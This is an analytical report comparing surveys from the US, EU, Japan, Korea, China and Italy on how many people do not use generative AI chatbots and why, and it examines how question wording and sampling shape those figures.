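# Why people do not use generative AI, and how their reasons compare with early adopters' motives

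## What counts as not using generative AI, and how many people do not use it?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Most people know it through chatbots, which they use by typing or talking. These include ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and rivals such as Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. The term also covers image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E, which Ireland's Central Statistics Office listed with ChatGPT and Copilot when it defined the term in *Generative AI*.

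In the latest large surveys, about half of American adults and two thirds of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union reported not using generative AI. Other polls found a much lower share among Americans. Much of this difference comes from how pollsters define use and whom they reach.

Adoption means using generative AI at all, regardless of how often (frequency) or for how many different purposes (breadth). A non-user is someone who reports no use in the period a survey asks about. Because that period varies, a person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back can be a user in one survey and a non-user in another. Deliberate non-users have decided against the tools or see no use for them, while held-back non-users do not know about the tools, cannot operate them or lack access to them.

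### Two theories of adoption

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) drew together studies of how people take up new things, such as farmers buying hybrid seed. Rogers saw this as a social process. People are unsure whether the new thing will help them, so they look at what happened to those who tried it before, and each adopter makes the next a little easier to persuade. The number of people adopting in each period tends to rise and fall in a bell shape. Rogers divided the bell at the average date of adoption and at whole standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from it. Innovators are the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early majority the next 34%, the late majority the next 34%, and laggards the last 16%. Rogers derived these percentages from the shape of the curve rather than by counting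 adopters.

In his account, early adopters are the people their neighbours go to for advice. The early majority thinks for a while before adopting, and the late majority adopts out of necessity or under social pressure. Laggards, often the people with the least money to risk, judge new things by what worked in the past.

The half of Americans who do not use chatbots cannot yet be classed as Rogers's late majority and laggards. Rogers sorted people by when they adopted, so nobody can place a person who has not adopted, or work out the average adoption date while the technology is still spreading. He also had no category for people who never adopt. He complained of a "pro-innovation bias" in his field, the assumption that everybody ought to adopt sooner or later, which the word "laggard" tends to encourage.

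This report uses "early adopter" more loosely than Rogers did, to mean anyone who used ChatGPT within about six months of its release. The group is close in size to Rogers's innovators and early adopters combined, who make up 16%. According to trend figures in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, eight months after its release.

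The technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989, describes how an individual responds to a piece of software, whereas Rogers described whole populations. Perceived usefulness is how far the person believes the software would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would take no effort. Davis tested both on 152 users of four programs. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much people in one group said they used a program, and of 0.85 with how much people in another group expected to use one (1 would be a perfect match). For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. When Davis put both into one equation, ease of use added little, so he suggested that it matters mainly because easier programs seem more useful.

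Davis's model helps distinguish "I have no need of it" from "I don't know how to use it", two answers that non-users in several countries commonly give. It is less useful for understanding people who avoid generative AI because of distrust, privacy concerns or principle. Davis was studying people's use of software at work, and his model has no separate term for these motives.

### The main counts

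In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% said that they do and 51% that they do not. Pew recruits its standing panel by writing to a random sample of addresses from the postal service's delivery file, which covers 90% to 98% of the population, and inviting the adult with the next birthday in each household (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*). Of the 5,854 panel members whom Pew approached for this survey, 87% took part, 4,930 of them online and 189 by telephone. The margin of sampling error is ±1.6 percentage points, so the survey does not establish that non-users are a majority.

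Before weighting, the sample had more chatbot users (2,605) than non-users (2,502). After Pew weighted the answers to match the make-up of the population, non-users outnumbered users. This is partly because Pew had deliberately included extra Asian adults, who use chatbots more than other Americans do, according to Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026).

In a much larger European survey in 2025, national statistical institutes questioned around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, face to face, by telephone or online. The survey asked whether people had used generative AI tools in the last three months "to create content" such as text, images, code or videos, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). Across the EU, 32.7% had, according to The Sofia Globe's news report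 *Eurostat*. National shares ranged from 17.8% in Romania to 48.4% in Denmark, with Italy at 19.9%. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) gives a figure of 56% for Norway, which is outside the EU.

Most countries hold these interviews in the second quarter and ask about the first, so the European figure describes early 2025 and is about a year older than Pew's. Eurostat had not asked about AI before, and plans to update its article in April 2027. Trindade Pereira and Dumitru (2026) report a similar level in 2025, a little over a third, for the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD.

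South Korea's science ministry surveyed 50,750 people aged 3 and over, in 22,671 households, for 2025. The Korean news site DigitalToday reports that 44.5% had used generative AI. Son reports a lower figure, 38.9%, from another government survey for the same year. According to the Korea Times' *4 in 10 Koreans use generative AI*, that survey sampled 4,324 people aged 18 to 72 who use a smartphone at least once a day. One would expect a higher share of users in that group than in a survey that includes toddlers and the very old. Who took part therefore cannot explain the gap, but differences in wording or timing may.

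The China Internet Network Information Center, China's official internet body, put the number of generative AI users at 602 million in December 2025, or 42.8%, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the number had passed 700 million and the rate 50% by the end of June 2026. These percentages imply a base of about 1.4 billion people, which is China's whole population, including infants, so the share among adults is probably higher.

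Some polls find far fewer non-users. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey of 1,505 US adults, in which 65% had used a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) in the past week alone. *個人におけるAI利用* (総務省, 2026), a chapter of the Japanese communications ministry's yearly white paper, puts the share who have ever used generative AI at 58.8% in Japan, 75.6% in the United States and 93.6% in China.

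| Source | Place and date | What counts as use | People covered | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US, February 2026 | "ever use" a chatbot | adults | 51% |
| Rainie and Anderson | US, May 2026 | a large language model in the past week | adults | 35% |
| 総務省 (Japan's ministry) | US, early 2026 | any generative tool, ever | online panel, 15 to 69 | 24% |
| Eurostat | EU, 2025 | any generative tool in the last three months | 16 to 74 | 67% |
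| DigitalToday | South Korea, 2025 | generative AI, ever | aged 3 and over | 56% |
| Son | South Korea, 2025 | generative AI, ever | daily smartphone users, 18 to 72 | 61% |
| 総務省 (Japan's ministry) | Japan, early 2026 | any generative tool, ever | online panel, 15 to 69 | 41% |
| Xinhua | China, June 2026 | users of generative AI | whole population | under 50% |

### How the question moves the answer

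In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, but in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. The 2026 question is about habit, so someone who tried ChatGPT and stopped using it can truthfully answer no. The result therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) that half of American adults have never used a chatbot.

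The Japanese answers give a rough estimate of how much the period matters. Of the 58.8% who had ever used generative AI, 5.1% had not done so in the past year, and another 9.6% used it at least once a year but not every month. Excluding the lapsed users leaves about 56% of the sample, and excluding the occasional users as well leaves about 50%. A question about the last three months would give a figure between these two, so asking it instead of "ever" would raise the share of non-users by between 3 and 9 percentage points. That is too little to explain the gap between Pew's 49% and Eurostat's 32.7%. The year between the surveys and real differences between the countries presumably explain much of the rest.

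The range of tools a survey counts matters about as much. Pew's survey treats a person who uses only an image generator or a coding tool as a non-user, while Eurostat's treats them as a user. In the Japanese ministry's survey, 55.0% of the Japanese sample had used a text tool and 58.8% had used any generative AI tool, a gap of about four points. In its American sample the gap was about ten points (65.4% and 75.6%). Eurostat's survey may also miss some people whom Pew's would count, because its question is about creating content. In Pew's survey, 86% of chatbot users search for information with chatbots, and someone who does only that might not think of it as creating anything.

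Whether surveys include people who are offline makes a smaller difference. The CSO found that 42% of people in Ireland aged 16 and over who had been online in the previous three months use generative AI. Eurostat's rates include everyone in the age range, online or not. In the EU, 94% had been online in the previous three months, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, so excluding the rest would raise the EU rate only from about 33% to 35%.

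The share of households using generative AI would be higher than the share of people using it, because a household counts as a user if even one member is. If each adult in a two-adult household had an independent 49% chance of using a chatbot, 74% of such households would contain at least one user (1 − 0.51² = 0.74). Couples tend to resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, though still above 49%. Eurostat and the Korean ministry both sample through households but report figures for individuals. Most of the available household figures concern spending. For example, Illingworth cites card data from the American bank PNC in which about 2% of US households pay for a generative AI subscription. This figure does not indicate how many households use generative AI, because the main chatbots have free versions.

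### People who say "never" and read AI summaries

Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the links. When Pew asked the same 5,119 adults whether they ever read these summaries, 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% were not sure. Only 49% use chatbots. Even if every chatbot user reads the summaries, 11% of adults read them but don't use chatbots, which is more than one in five non-users. The real share is likely higher, because some chatbot users surely skip the summaries.

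These people are non-users under the definition above because they asked for search results, not the generated text that came with them. They also count as non-users under Pew's question about chatbots and Eurostat's question about creating content. Generative AI has still reached them, however. If only people who neither use a chatbot nor knowingly read a summary were counted, the American share of non-users would fall from 51% to at most 40%.

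Respondents differ in what they regard as using generative AI, and this may be one reason for the high count in the Elon University poll. Most of the poll's figures for single products are close to Pew's, even though Rainie and Anderson report use in the past week and Pew reports any use. ChatGPT is at 43% in the Elon poll and 44% in Pew's, Copilot at 19% and 17%, and Meta AI at 13% and 14%. Gemini is the exception, at 38% and 24%. Google uses the Gemini name for features inside its other products as well as for a chatbot, and some respondents may have counted those features. This is a guess, because the two polls were three months apart and used different samples, but Gemini accounts for almost all of the disagreement in these figures.

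Other data also leave it unclear who counts as a non-user. In Pew's survey, 51% of adults thought they interacted with some kind of AI at least once a day, while 24% used a chatbot that often. In South Korea, 67.0% had encountered AI services in settings such as housing and transport, while 44.5% had used generative AI. For China, TechNode (2026) reports that the data firm QuestMobile estimated 499 million monthly users of stand-alone AI apps in May 2026. QuestMobile counts AI features built into other products separately, and some of the official 700 million users may be in that separate count.

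### Whom the surveys miss

People who avoid computers are unlikely to sign up for online questionnaires, so a survey that recruits from people who did sign up will find too few non-users. The Japanese ministry's survey suggests how large the error can get. The news article *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026) explains that the respondents came from a survey company's pool of registered members, with 1,236 in Japan and 624 in each of the other countries. Although the company balanced them by age and sex, 75.6% of the American respondents had used generative AI, compared with the 49% Pew found that same winter.

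The ministry's broader question and its upper age limit of 69 explain some of this. They can hardly explain all of it, because only 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots in Pew's survey, and no other age group uses them more. The difference is starker in China, where the official count of 602 million users in December 2025 is about 54% of the country's 1.125 billion internet users, while the online panel's figure a month or two later was 93.6%. Panel members evidently differ from the general population in more ways than being online.

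The ministry's averaging method also understates the share of non-users. Its 58.8% usage figure for Japan is the plain mean of six age groups, so people aged 15 to 19 count as much as everyone in their fifties. Among people aged 20 and over, the figure is 52.2%.

Because Pew picks the addresses and interviews some people by telephone, its design avoids the worst of this problem, but not all of it. The cumulative response rate is 3%, after accounting for people who refused to join the panel or later left it. Weighting corrects imbalances in characteristics for which population figures exist, but it can't correct for a dislike of screens that is unrelated to those characteristics. If one adult in twenty were out of Pew's reach for that reason, and none of them used a chatbot, the true rate of use would be about 47% instead of 49%. Pew also leaves out people who live in institutions, and interviews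 only in English and Spanish. Eurostat's national institutes, some of which interview face to face, are more likely to reach people who are never online, but they don't survey anyone over 74.

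## What reasons do non-users give?

Non-users most often say that they don't need generative AI or aren't interested in it. Many also worry about their personal data, but the share who give this as a reason ranges from 7% to 79%, depending on how pollsters ask the question.

### What American non-users told Pew

Pew presented the 2,502 non-users in its February 2026 survey with five possible reasons for not using chatbots. It asked them to rate each one as a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. Pew Research Center reports these shares (rounding puts some totals a point off):

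| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 14% |

The last column adds up to 307%, so the average non-user cited about three of the five reasons. The major reasons alone add up to 191%, or nearly two per person. Many non-users therefore appear in more than one row. At least 38% must have said both that they were not interested and that they did not know how to use a chatbot (83 + 55 − 100 = 38). At least 62% must have been both uninterested and concerned about their personal information.

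Fear of being judged is the only item that most non-users (85%) rated as not a reason, according to Pew Research Center (2026). People may not like to admit to this fear, but nearly all of them answered online, without an interviewer.

The questionnaire that Pew Research Center (2026) published has no item for lack of need, cost, objections on principle or never having heard of chatbots. Non-users also could not state a reason in their own words. Someone who avoids chatbots because of AI's possible effects on jobs or the environment could only rate the five reasons listed, of which "not interested" is probably the closest.

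### What other surveys found

In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 64% of non-users in the EU said their main reason was that they felt no need for generative AI tools. Another 14% were not sure how to use them, 9% had not known about them and 7% had privacy or security concerns, which leaves about 6% for everything else. In *Measuring how people use AI*, Attwenger (2024) of Eurostat presented the question to other statisticians before the fieldwork began. It offers those four reasons, with safety included alongside privacy and security, and "other". Attwenger explained that respondents may tick only one because EU rules cap the whole survey at 139 variables.

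The national institutes work from a model questionnaire (Eurostat, 2024). Spain's institute, INE, published national results for the same five answers. Of 21.7 million non-users, 67.1% said the tools were not necessary, 43.8% had concerns about privacy, security or protection, 43.4% did not know how to use them, 24.7% had not known they existed, and 27.8% had other reasons. These shares add up to 207%, so respondents could evidently give more than one answer.

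The polling company Ipsos asked Americans what keeps them from using AI tools. Ipsos' *Perceived lack of benefits is the biggest barrier to generative AI adoption* reports that 33% see no need for them, 26% don't trust them to be accurate and useful, 19% see no benefit, 17% don't understand how to use them and 10% can't afford them. Ipsos describes these as shares of "people" and includes some who are very familiar with the tools, so the respondents probably included users. If so, the percentages are lower than they would be for non-users alone.

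総務省, Japan's communications ministry, asked people who had never used a generative AI text tool why they hadn't, and let them choose more than one of nine reasons. Lack of need was the most common reason in Japan (42.4%), the United States (47.7%) and Germany (50.9%). In Japan, 38.8% said they didn't know how to use the tools, about twice the American share. In China, more people chose not knowing how (32.9%) than lack of need (24.7%), but these figures cover only about 73 people because most of the Chinese panel had used a text tool.

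The reasons ranked differently in the South Korean government's survey of daily smartphone users. The most common, at 63.5%, was not knowing how to use generative AI or finding it hard to learn. Son reports that the next four were cost (59.2%), difficulty in choosing a service (59.1%), privacy (59.0%) and ethical issues (59.0%). Four such different reasons would be unlikely to get nearly the same share if people had weighed each one, so many respondents may have agreed with whatever was on the list. The high figure for cost also suggests this, because the main chatbots have free versions and only 6.9% of the Americans in the Japanese ministry's survey named cost.

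| Source and country | How people answered | No need or no interest | Don't know how | Privacy or security | Accuracy or quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US | rated every reason | 83% | 55% | 79% | 76% |
| 総務省, US | ticked any that applied | 48% | 19% | 20% | 13% |
| 総務省, Japan | ticked any that applied | 42% | 39% | 10% | 7% |
| INE, Spain | could give several | 67% | 43% | 44% | not offered |
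| Eurostat, EU | gave one main reason | 64% | 14% | 7% | not offered |

### Why privacy gets 79% in one survey and 7% in another

The same opinions can produce different poll results depending on how the question is asked. Suppose ten non-users all see no use for a chatbot, and eight of them also dislike the thought of a company keeping what they type. If a pollster asks them to rate both reasons, 80% would cite privacy. If the pollster asks only for the main reason and all ten choose lack of usefulness, none would cite privacy.

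Something similar seems to explain the gap between Pew's figure and Eurostat's. Counting only major reasons already lowers Pew's 79% to 54%. Surveys in Spain and the EU offered the same five answers in the same year, but the Spanish survey let people choose several and the EU survey allowed only one. "No need" was almost level, at 67% in Spain and 64% in the EU. Privacy was at 44% in Spain and 7% in the EU, and not knowing how was at 43% and 14%. Lack of need gains little when people can give more answers, presumably because people who have this reason tend to put it first. The other reasons often come second or third, so a question about the main reason misses them.

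Some of the difference may be specific to Spain, since attitudes also vary by country. In Ireland, 19% of internet users who had not used generative AI cited privacy, security or safety concerns, according to the CSO. That share is much higher than in the EU as a whole, even though Irish respondents also seem to have given one reason each, since the shares for lack of need (54%), not knowing how (20%) and privacy add up to 93%. Irish women cited these concerns far more often than men (24% and 13%).

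People also tend to agree with more reasons when they rate each one than when they tick reasons on a list, because they have to decide about every reason and can't stop once one or two seem sufficient. The Americans in the Japanese ministry's survey ticked an average of 1.4 reasons out of nine, while Pew's non-users accepted an average of 3.1 out of five in the same winter. The ministry's figures cover only about 216 Americans who had volunteered for an online panel, and such volunteers may worry less about their data than most people. That could explain part of the gap between 20% and 79% on privacy, but hardly most of it.

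The order of the questions and answers may help to explain the gap in the privacy figures. Pew shuffled its five reasons for each respondent, whereas "no need" comes first in the version of Eurostat's question that Attwenger presented, and people reading a list tend to favour the early entries. Pew had also asked the same people, earlier in the interview, whether the growing use of AI would make their personal information more or less secure, which may have put privacy in their minds. The wording of the privacy item doesn't help to explain the gap. Eurostat's version covers security and safety as well as privacy, while Pew's covers only the use of personal information, so wording alone should have made the European figure higher.

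A lack of concern among Europeans cannot explain the 7% either. In a separate EU survey, 39% named privacy or data protection as a barrier to using AI, 36% named inaccurate information and 32% named ethical issues or misuse, according to the European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). These answers show that many Europeans worry about privacy, but they are not figures for non-users, because HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) describes them as barriers to *increased* use. Together, the surveys suggest that concern about privacy is widespread among non-users but that few of them, at least in Europe, would put it first.

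The European results don't show how common it is to avoid generative AI because of distrust in its accuracy. Eurostat and INE did not offer that reason as an answer, so people with this concern could only tick "other" or pick a less fitting answer.

### How 64% becomes 39%

In Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026), 39% give lack of need as their reason for not using generative AI, 8% lack of knowledge, 5% not knowing that the tools exist and 4% privacy and security. These figures are lower than the 64%, 14%, 9% and 7% from the same survey because they are percentages of a larger group.

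EIGE's *Individuals*, a description of the dataset on the website of the European Institute for Gender Equality, lists three possible bases for the dataset's percentages: all individuals, people who used the internet in the last three months, and people who did not use generative AI in that time. The 64% is a share of non-users. If it covered every non-user, the corresponding share of all individuals would be 64% of 67%, or 43%, which is too high. The figures fit if Eurostat asked only people who go online. Since 94% had used the internet and 33% had used generative AI, 61% of the population were online but not using it, and 64% of 61% is 39%. The same calculation gives 8.5%, 5.5% and 4.3% for the other three reasons, which match the published 8%, 5% and 4%, allowing for rounding.

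The 39% is a share of all individuals, but the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform presents it as a share of those who haven't yet used the tools, which understates lack of need among them by 25 points. Using all individuals as the base also distorts comparisons between countries, because a country with many users gets a low figure whatever its non-users think. In Norway, where 56% use generative AI, the figure for lack of need could not exceed 44% even if every non-user gave that answer. Poland's 54% and Germany's 49%, which Eurostat highlights as high, therefore partly reflect how many people there do not use the tools.

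The calculation also implies that the 6% of the population who don't use the internet, about one in eleven non-users of generative AI, gave no reason for not using it. Eurostat did ask them why they don't use the internet. The most common reason was again lack of need, given by 3% of the population, compared with 2% for difficulty.

### What "no need" and "not interested" can mean

The two answers differ slightly. Eurostat's question covers the past three months, so a person who expects to need a chatbot next year can truthfully answer that there was no need, while Pew's item describes an attitude. Ipsos also separates having no need from seeing no benefit. For example, a retired person who writes very little may have no need of a chatbot, while an accountant who tried one on tax questions and found the handbook quicker has a need but sees no benefit.

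A person who gives any of these answers may have made an informed judgement, may not know what the tools do, or may be politely refusing to use them.

Some non-users clearly know what they are turning down. Among people who told Ipsos that they were "very familiar" with AI tools, one in four still saw no need for them. This fits badly with Ipsos's view that the lack of perceived need is a marketing problem that the right advertising could probably solve. In Spain, the share of non-users who call the tools unnecessary rises with education, from 56.2% among those who did not finish primary school to 75.9% among those with a doctorate. The share who did not know the tools existed falls from 43.8% to 12.8% between the same groups. If people called the tools unnecessary mainly because they knew little about them, one would expect that answer to be most common among those who know least.

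Among ICT workers in Spain who don't use generative AI, 75.5% found it unnecessary and only 16.7% did not know how to use it, assuming that two labels in INE's English table are swapped. They appear to be, because the table lists 11.8 million non-users as ICT workers, which would be nearly everyone in work who doesn't use the tools, and 160,507 as other workers. If the smaller group is the ICT workers, they make up less than 1% of Spain's non-users.

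Other answers point to ignorance. In Pew's survey, 13% of all adults had heard nothing about chatbots. Assuming that these people don't use them, they make up about a quarter of non-users. Only 17% of non-users did not give lack of interest as a reason, so at least roughly one non-user in twelve said they weren't interested in chatbots despite having heard nothing about them. Ignorance is probably more common than that, because people who have heard "a little" about chatbots may have little idea of what one could do for them.

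Eurostat's 64% probably includes people like this as well. In Spain, 24.7% of non-users had not known that the tools existed, compared with 9% in the EU. INE's *Survey on Equipment and Use of Information and Communication Technologies* (2025) found that 37.9% of Spaniards use generative AI, more than the EU average, so they are unlikely to be so much worse informed. More likely, many Europeans who had not known about the tools ticked "no need" when they could give only one answer. The Spanish figure may be somewhat inflated, though. One in eight non-users with a doctorate said they had never heard of ChatGPT or anything like it, which is odd, and some may have meant that they did not know the particular products the interviewer named.

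Refusal is the hardest of the three to detect in questions about reasons. A question about uses from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) comes closer to detecting it. The ministry asked its whole Japanese sample, including users, about eleven purposes, with separate answers for having no need to use AI for that purpose and not wanting to.

| Purpose (Japan) | No need to use AI for it | Don't want to use AI for it |
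|---|---|---|
| Understanding information | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| Translation | 20.8% | 10.0% |
| Creating content | 27.1% | 13.3% |
| Everyday conversation | 29.6% | 17.2% |
| Programming and data processing | 36.7% | 15.0% |

Across all eleven purposes, "no need" ranges from 14% to 37%. It is highest for programming, which most people never do, and this is consistent with people thinking about their own lives when they answered. "Don't want to" stays between 10% and 17%. Much the same group may be refusing each time, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm that. "No need" therefore seems to be more than a polite refusal for these respondents. Eurostat's and Pew's surveys offer no separate way to refuse, so people who object to AI may still end up under "no need" or "not interested".

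Better data could show how common each meaning of "no need" is. A survey could test what non-users know about chatbots, rather than ask how familiar they feel, and compare the reasons given by well-informed people with those given by the rest. It could also ask whether they had ever tried one, since someone who gave up ChatGPT after a month means something different by "no need" from someone who has never opened it. An experiment could randomly select half of a group of non-users and show them how a chatbot handles tasks from their own week. If far fewer of them than of the other half then reported no need, it would mean that much of the "no need" response came from not knowing what chatbots can do.

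None of the surveys described here does any of this. Ipsos comes closest by splitting its answers by familiarity, but respondents rated their own familiarity. Pew could go further with data it already has, because it asked the same 2,502 people how much they had heard about chatbots and why they don't use them. Its published results give only separate totals for each question.

### Reasons and causes

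A reason that non-users sincerely give may not be what keeps them from using generative AI. In Pew's survey, 71% of all adults expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Only 51% of adults were non-users, so even if all of them held this view, at least 20% of adults, or about four in ten chatbot users, held it too. These users' worry is about AI in general and may be milder than that of non-users, but they use chatbots anyway. Likewise, 16% of chatbot users have little or no confidence in their ability to use one.

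Asking non-users for their reasons can't show that concern about privacy stops people from using generative AI. Researchers would need to compare non-users with otherwise similar users, or reduce the concern for some people at random and see whether more of them start. Pew put its five reasons only to people who had already said they don't use chatbots, so its survey can't show how many users would have agreed with the same statements before they started.

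Not using generative AI can also produce the reasons people give for not using it. People usually learn to use a chatbot by trying one, so not knowing how is partly a result of not using one. Lack of interest may also result from non-use, if people become interested only after a chatbot has done something useful for them. And if a pollster reads out a list of respectable reasons, someone who has stayed away out of habit may well agree with several they had never thought of.

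## Which non-users abstain by choice, and which are held back?

Estimates of the share of non-users who abstain by choice range from about a quarter to about three fifths. Much of that range probably comes from how researchers classify the large group of people who say they have no use for generative AI. Some count them as abstaining by choice, while others count only people who have actively opted out.

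### Wyatt's four types

The distinction is older than chatbots. Sally Wyatt, who studies technology and society, and her colleagues examined people who stay off the internet in *They Came, They Surfed, They Went Back to the Beach*. Wyatt (2003), in *Non-Users Also Matter*, objected to the habit of treating every non-user as deprived, because some people don't want the thing they lack. Page, Wisniewski and colleagues, in *Social media's have-nots*, describe the resulting typology as a combination of two questions: whether the person used the technology before, and whether the person or outside circumstances decided the matter. With examples from generative AI, it looks like this:

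| | Never used it | Used it and stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By choice | Resisters, such as an illustrator who objects to how companies trained image generators | Rejecters, such as someone who tried ChatGPT and found it unreliable |
| Held back | The excluded, such as someone who has never heard of chatbots | The expelled, such as an employee whose firm has blocked them |

All four types of non-user exist. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT expelled users from the service nationwide, though *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people found ways around the ban.

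But most surveys can't be used to fill in the table, because they don't record whether non-users have ever tried the tools. Figures from Japan's communications ministry imply that about one in nine people in its sample who hadn't used the tools in the past year had used them before, but they don't show how many of those former users stopped by choice.

People excluded from the early internet lacked a computer or a connection. Most Europeans and Americans can now open a free chatbot on a phone they already own, so most of those still excluded in Europe and the US are people who don't know about the tools or can't work them.

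Later researchers added types that span the categories in Wyatt's table, and Page and colleagues list several. Limiters keep using a technology but set their own limits on it. After a data breach, one participant in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) cut back sharply on ChatGPT and stopped signing in. Displaced users benefit from a technology through someone else, such as a man whose daughter asks Gemini his questions for him.

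The typology handles indifference least well. Page and colleagues class uninterested people as resisters because nothing external prevents them from using generative AI, but someone who has never thought about chatbots isn't resisting them.

### The Italian survey

Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults online between May and August 2025. They showed each person a list of chatbots and counted the 373 people who had used none of them in the past 12 months as non-users. Of these, 151 (40.5%) did not know that chatbots existed or were unable to use them. The other 222 (59.5%) abstained by preference or because they saw no use for the tools.

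The two groups differed in what might lead them to start. Among the held-back non-users, 70.2% wanted help with understanding and using chatbots, and only 12.6% were completely uninterested in future use, compared with 31.9% of the deliberate non-users. About two thirds of the deliberate non-users therefore did not rule chatbots out, and both groups wanted guarantees about privacy and reliability, so many deliberate non-users seem to be rejecting the tools as they are now.

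The two groups are also less distinct than the percentages suggest. Savoldi and colleagues found that 76.2% of all non-users had no training in AI or language technology, compared with 51.2% of users. Even if every held-back non-user was untrained, at least 60% of the deliberate ones must have been untrained too. Their choice can still be informed, because deciding against a chatbot doesn't require training, but some of them might struggle to use one if they changed their minds. In Pew's survey, too, many non-users cited both lack of interest and not knowing how. Such people belong in both groups, but a survey that assigns each person to one group counts them in only one.

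The survey's main weakness is that respondents selected themselves. Savoldi and colleagues shared the questionnaire through social media, mailing lists, messaging apps and newspapers, and asked people to pass it on. Graduates made up 69.4% of respondents, compared with roughly 15% of the Italian population. Users of generative AI made up 80.4%, whereas Eurostat found that 19.9% of people in Italy had used it in the previous three months. The researchers reweighted the answers by gender, age and region, which changed the results little but didn't correct for education.

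People who struggle with computers are less likely to see or finish an online questionnaire, so the true share of held-back non-users in Italy may well be above 40%. Eurostat's EU-wide results don't confirm this, since only 23% of non-users said their main reason was not knowing how to use the tools or not knowing they existed. But asking only for the main reason misses many people who have such difficulties. The Italian split suggests that both groups are large.

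### Opting out in the United States

A US survey has a better sample, although it asked a narrower question. The Census Bureau draws the sample for its online Household Pulse Survey from its master list of addresses and weights the answers to match the population. One wave included the survey's first questions on AI, and Ford and Ford (2026) analysed the answers in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists* for the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank.

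Ford and Ford classed 2,645 respondents as non-users because these people reported that nobody in their household had used an AI tool in the past two months. The survey also asked whether they had actively opted out of using AI. Of the 2,062 who answered yes or no, 32.4% said yes. That percentage excludes the other 583, who were not sure. Counting them as not having opted out, which seems fair for people who can't remember deciding, lowers the share to about a quarter.

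Ford and Ford then estimated how much each characteristic changes the chance that a non-user has opted out when the others are held equal:

| Non-users compared | Difference in the chance of having opted out | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 7.5 points higher | yes |
| Teleworkers with others | about 10 points higher | yes |
| Aged 60 to 69 with aged 18 to 29 | about 4 points lower | no |
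| Aged 70 and over with aged 18 to 29 | about 22 points lower | yes |
| Graduate degree with no college | about 4 points higher | no |
| Household income of $150,000 or more with the lowest group | almost none | no |
| Hispanic with white | about 11 points lower | yes |
| Black with white | about 11 points lower | no |
| Asian with white | about 35 points lower | yes |

Income, education and, among people under 70, age strongly predict whether Americans use AI, but they barely predict whether a non-user has opted out. A poor non-user without a degree is about as likely to have decided against AI as a rich one with a doctorate. Refusal is therefore not limited to the educated, and non-users with little schooling are not necessarily held back.

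The other results need more care. Ford and Ford suggest that the low figure for people over 70 may reflect a lack of knowledge, which makes sense because people cannot opt out of something they have not heard of. The figure for Asian non-users is probably based on few people, since the shares that Ford and Ford publish imply that Asian adults make up only about 3% of non-users, or some 70 people in a sample of this size. Only 32% of all non-users had opted out, so a gap of 35 points would mean that almost no Asian non-users had done so. Asian non-users were probably less likely to have opted out, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

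The survey doesn't record why anyone opted out. Ford and Ford wonder whether teleworkers are rebelling against a threat to their jobs, since teleworkers who use AI worry more than other users about its effect on their careers. Alternatively, respondents may have taken "opting out" to mean switching off a feature, and people who spend the day in office software encounter more AI features.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt* (2026) found that concern about AI's effects on mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs was associated with lower use among both sexes, but more strongly among women, especially young and digitally skilled women, who are unlikely to be held back by a lack of skill. This supports the idea that more women than men refuse generative AI on social grounds, but doesn't establish it, because the result is a correlation and concerns how often people use the tools rather than whether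 they use them at all.

The survey asks about households, so it also leaves out people who refuse to use generative AI but live with a user, such as a woman who avoids ChatGPT but whose husband uses it every day.

The other two thirds of American non-users are not necessarily held back. Ford and Ford call them passive, a label that covers both people who have had no occasion to use AI and people who don't know about it. Savoldi and colleagues counted Italians who saw no use for chatbots as deliberate non-users. This difference in classification may explain much of the gap between 32.4% and 59.5%. No way of classifying these people is neutral, because people can see no use for AI whether or not they know much about it. They may also see no use for it partly because developers built the tools for other people's tasks. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues point out in *Attention to Non-Adopters* that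 developers rely mainly on data from existing users.

### Refusal on principle

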